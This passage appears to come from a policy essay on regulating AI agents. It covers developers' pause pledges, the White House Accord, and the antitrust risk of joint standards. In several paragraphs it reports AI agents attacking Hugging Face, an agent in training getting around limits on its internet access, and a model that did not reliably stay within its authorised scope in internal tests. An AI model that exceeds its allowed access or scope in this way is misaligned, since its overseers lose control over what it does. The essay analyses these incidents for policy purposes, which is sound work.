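AI developers have a stronger case for complaining that regulation would help Chinese competitors than carmakers had for any equivalent complaint about foreign rivals. Foreign carmakers had to meet the same emission limits to sell cars in the United States, and Honda expected to meet them more easily than the Detroit carmakers did. An American limit on AI agents would bind a Chinese company that sold agents in the United States, but it would be much harder to enforce against a model that anyone can download. If American developers had to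 withdraw their agents for a year, some customers would probably switch to downloaded ones. This gives Congress a defensible reason to relax a deadline, even though the same fear of foreign powers led the administration to restrict Anthropic.

With so few developers, officials can also negotiate with each one separately. That makes supervision easier but can turn a general rule into separate private deals. A company deciding whether to spend $2 billion before a deadline would learn little from what happened in June 2026, except that the government might ban a model that had broken no published rule and then restore it without explaining what had changed. National security concerns are therefore likely to make a mandate less predictable and, on balance, less likely to survive in its original form.

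A statute with a published standard would reduce this uncertainty, and Anthropic says it wants something similar. Its June statement accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's support would be more convincing if it continued after one of its own models failed to meet the standard.

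### Promises made before anyone knows the price

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety framework, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

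A company gives up little by promising to pause until it has to stop, so the promise is weak evidence of what it will do then. The new condition is understandable for one developer, since pausing alone could lose it customers to a less careful rival. But if every developer adopted the same condition, only one with a clear lead would pause, and in a close race nobody would. This corresponds to the outcome in the invented example where none of the three developers invests. A mandate could remove the problem among the companies it covered by stopping them all at once, although it would not reach a Chinese rival.

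OpenAI paused some of its work later that year, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced that it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 20 an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would stop all other work in which its most capable models used tools, as the Press Trust of India reported, and would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

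Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a few days later that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Developers can evidently measure this problem well enough to act on it when it is common, even if nobody can yet verify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

These decisions reveal more than an early pledge would, because OpenAI had seen the danger and could estimate what it would lose by waiting. They also weaken the argument that any pause would be ruinous. But OpenAI was under some pressure, because California was investigating it by then. The company also decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, which is different from obeying a limit set by someone else.

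Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, after disclosing its own agents' attacks. The pause was a response to a specific failure, and it came six months after the company dropped a general promise to stop. Legislators should therefore be cautious about relying on the support developers give when a mandate is enacted, since the companies will be promising to comply before they know how much compliance will demand of them. Support may last longer if the law requires regular test results before the deadline, so that failures become visible while there is still time to fix them.

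### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four commitments: internal controls on training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

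CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting with officials. They would form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim to" have the board committees review compliance by January 31. If they keep to this timetable, they will have auditors about a year before Illinois requires audits.

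In the accord, the companies promised controls to stop models accessing systems "in unexpected ways", which is close to what a cap on agents leaving their scope would regulate. But the accord sets no maximum rate for such incidents and no common test for measuring them. A company that misses a date faces no penalty, and the companies will largely write the standards that their auditors check them against. The audits could still help a later mandate if they produced comparable figures on unauthorised access, which a regulator could use as a starting point for setting a limit.

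The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to slow AI development. These suits object to delaying the product itself, unlike the Justice Department's 1969 case, which accused carmakers of colluding to delay a safeguard. Developers would face less of this risk if a public authority set the standard and the deadline, because they would not have to agree on either among themselves.
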